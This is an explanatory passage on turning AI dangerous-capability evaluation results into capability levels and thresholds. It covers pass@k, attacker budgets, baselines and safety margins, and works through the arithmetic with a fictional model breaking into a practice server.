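Developers often want a single level for each ability, and Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes a way to get one. Evaluators sort tasks by difficulty, run each task several times and plot the average success rate against difficulty. The curve usually starts near 100% and falls to about zero. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a preset rate, such as 10%.

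Suppose the fictional model succeeds in 95% of runs at level 1, 70% at level 2, 30% at level 3, 6% at level 4 (the practice server's level) and never at level 5. If a model's level is the highest at which it succeeds in at least 10% of single runs, this one is at level 3. If the evaluators used pass@30 instead, its level 4 score would be 84%, which would put it at level 4. The 84% figure assumes that the model's success rate is about the same on every level 4 task.

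A fixed success rate also implies a different cost per success at different levels. A 10% rate means $40 per success if a run costs $4, and $4,000 if a run costs $400. Harder tasks usually need longer runs, so the same cut-off assumes a richer attacker at the top of the scale than at the bottom. Evaluators could instead derive the rate from the threat, such as an attacker with $1,000. At $4 a run, that attacker can pay for 250 runs and has an even chance of at least one success if the model succeeds in about 0.3% of runs. At $100 a run, the attacker can pay for only ten, and the model would have to succeed in about 6.7% of runs to give the same chance.

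METR's 2024 protocol instead sorted tasks into seven levels, each covering tasks that take people about four times as long as those in the level below. It added the levels' average success rates to get a total, L, and converted that into a time horizon of 4^L minutes, so any increase in a task's success rate lengthens the horizon. If the practice server were the only task in its level, raising its success rate from zero to 6% would lengthen the horizon by about 9%. Irregular's method would show little or no change, because the curve would cross 10% at the same or nearly the same place. If METR had measured the chance of at least one success in 30 runs, the same improvement would have made the horizon 3.2 times as long.

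Irregular then compares the levels with threat models. An attack usually requires several abilities, and more than one combination may work. An AI model poses the risk if it reaches the minimum levels for any one combination. A model that can only write convincing fraudulent emails cannot attack a large company's network by itself, but the danger is much greater if it can also exploit flaws and move between machines, even at a basic level. A small error in measuring one ability can therefore make a model appear to have a dangerous combination.

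### Does unlimited effort make every model dangerous?

The main objection to counting repeated tries is that any program with some chance of success will eventually cross the threshold. Pass@k approaches 100% as the number of runs grows, even for a program that types random letters, so a developer could not use the threshold to decide which models need safeguards.

Capping the effort at what the assumed attacker can afford answers most of this objection, because at-least-once success can then distinguish random typing from the fictional model. Suppose the server's password has eight random lower-case letters and each guess costs a thousandth of a cent. Random typing would cost about $2 million per success, so an attacker with $1,000 would have a 0.05% chance. The same $1,000 spent on the fictional model gives a 99% chance.

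Irregular recommends basing the limit on the resources of the relevant attackers instead of stopping each run after an arbitrary number of steps. Murray and colleagues' cyber scenarios use a scale from RAND that suggests suitable amounts. The table adds a harder target that the fictional model breaks into once in 10,000 runs:

| Assumed attacker | Budget | Runs at $4 | Practice server | Harder target |
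|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur working for several days | $1,000 | 250 | 99% | 2.5% |
| One to three people | $10,000 | 2,500 | Almost 100% | 22% |
| About ten professionals working for several months | $1 million | 250,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

With these caps, the harder target is out of reach for most amateurs but not for a criminal syndicate, so a developer can say whom the model would help. The budget should also cover the attacker's hours. An amateur with several days to spare could do the 20 hours of prompt work, but perhaps not as skilfully as the evaluators.

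A model's score can rise substantially even when the attacker's computing budget is tightly capped. Wei and colleagues allowed attackers eight hours on one advanced graphics processor, which cost less than $36. Their small model had solved 58% of the beginners' tasks in single runs, and the best strategy within that budget raised this score by more than 40% in relative terms. Part of the gain comes from comparing several tries with one, but a real attacker can also try several times.

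Evaluators can also put the same effort into testing whatever people would use without the new model. Suppose an older model costs $1 a run and breaks into the server once in 1,000 runs. For $120, it gives an attacker an 11% chance of success, compared with 45% for the new model with the simple prompt, so the new model adds a lot. If the older model succeeded once in 100 runs, it would give a 70% chance for the same money, and the new model would add nothing for this attacker. Irregular notes that a model can also make the world more dangerous just by cutting the cost of an attack, for example from $100,000 to $1,000.

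The comparison is fair only if the older model also gets 20 hours of prompt work. Otherwise, part of the difference comes from the evaluators' labour. Likewise, a comparison group of people needs the same hours and money as the group with the model, and that money can buy other kinds of help. Murray and colleagues cite offers of ready-made hacking kits for about $1,000 a month, so someone with that budget could use more than a search engine.

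Comparing each model only with the last one can hide a large cumulative increase in risk. If five successive models each raised an attacker's chance of success by ten percentage points, each increase might not look alarming, but the total would be fifty points. A baseline from a fixed date, such as OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, avoids this problem.

### When evaluators spend less than attackers

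The opposite worry is that evaluators try less hard than real attackers will. The fictional team spent $800 on runs and 20 hours on prompts, while a syndicate could spend a thousand times as much. Attackers also learn from their failures. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, rewriting the prompt after each failure worked better than repeating it, so pass@k with a fixed prompt understates what even an unskilled attacker can achieve. They recommend that evaluators at least increase the number and length of runs until the score stops rising, and show that it has stopped.

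Irregular suggests spending on an evaluation in proportion to the damage that misuse could cause. A test that costs $800 may be enough for an attack that would cost its victims a few thousand dollars, but not for one that could shut down a power grid. METR judged effort by its results instead. If a team at an AI developer couldn't improve a model's performance much in a month, METR considered that moderately good evidence that nobody else would without a large effort. The team may still have missed a simple trick, and general progress in building agents may later make the improvement easy.

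A safety margin allows for what the evaluators did not find. For the fictional model, 20 hours of prompt work tripled the success rate. If the developer thinks attackers might triple it again, the developer should divide the cut-off for single-run success by three, from 10% to about 3.3%. The model's 6% success rate would then cross the threshold, even for targets that allow only one try. On cost, the model crosses the threshold without a margin, since $200 was already far below the limit. Margins therefore matter most when the measured result is close to the cut-off, and the developer should set their size before seeing the result.

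A wide margin will sometimes trigger safeguards for a model that does not need them. To address this, METR proposed in 2024 that the first threshold be very conservative and the first response to crossing it be easy to carry out. The developer would pause long enough to design a more thorough evaluation, and would take more burdensome measures only if that evaluation confirmed the danger. METR recognized that a company under pressure to release a model could design the second evaluation to produce the result it wanted, so it wanted independent experts, and where possible the public, to examine the new tests and their results.
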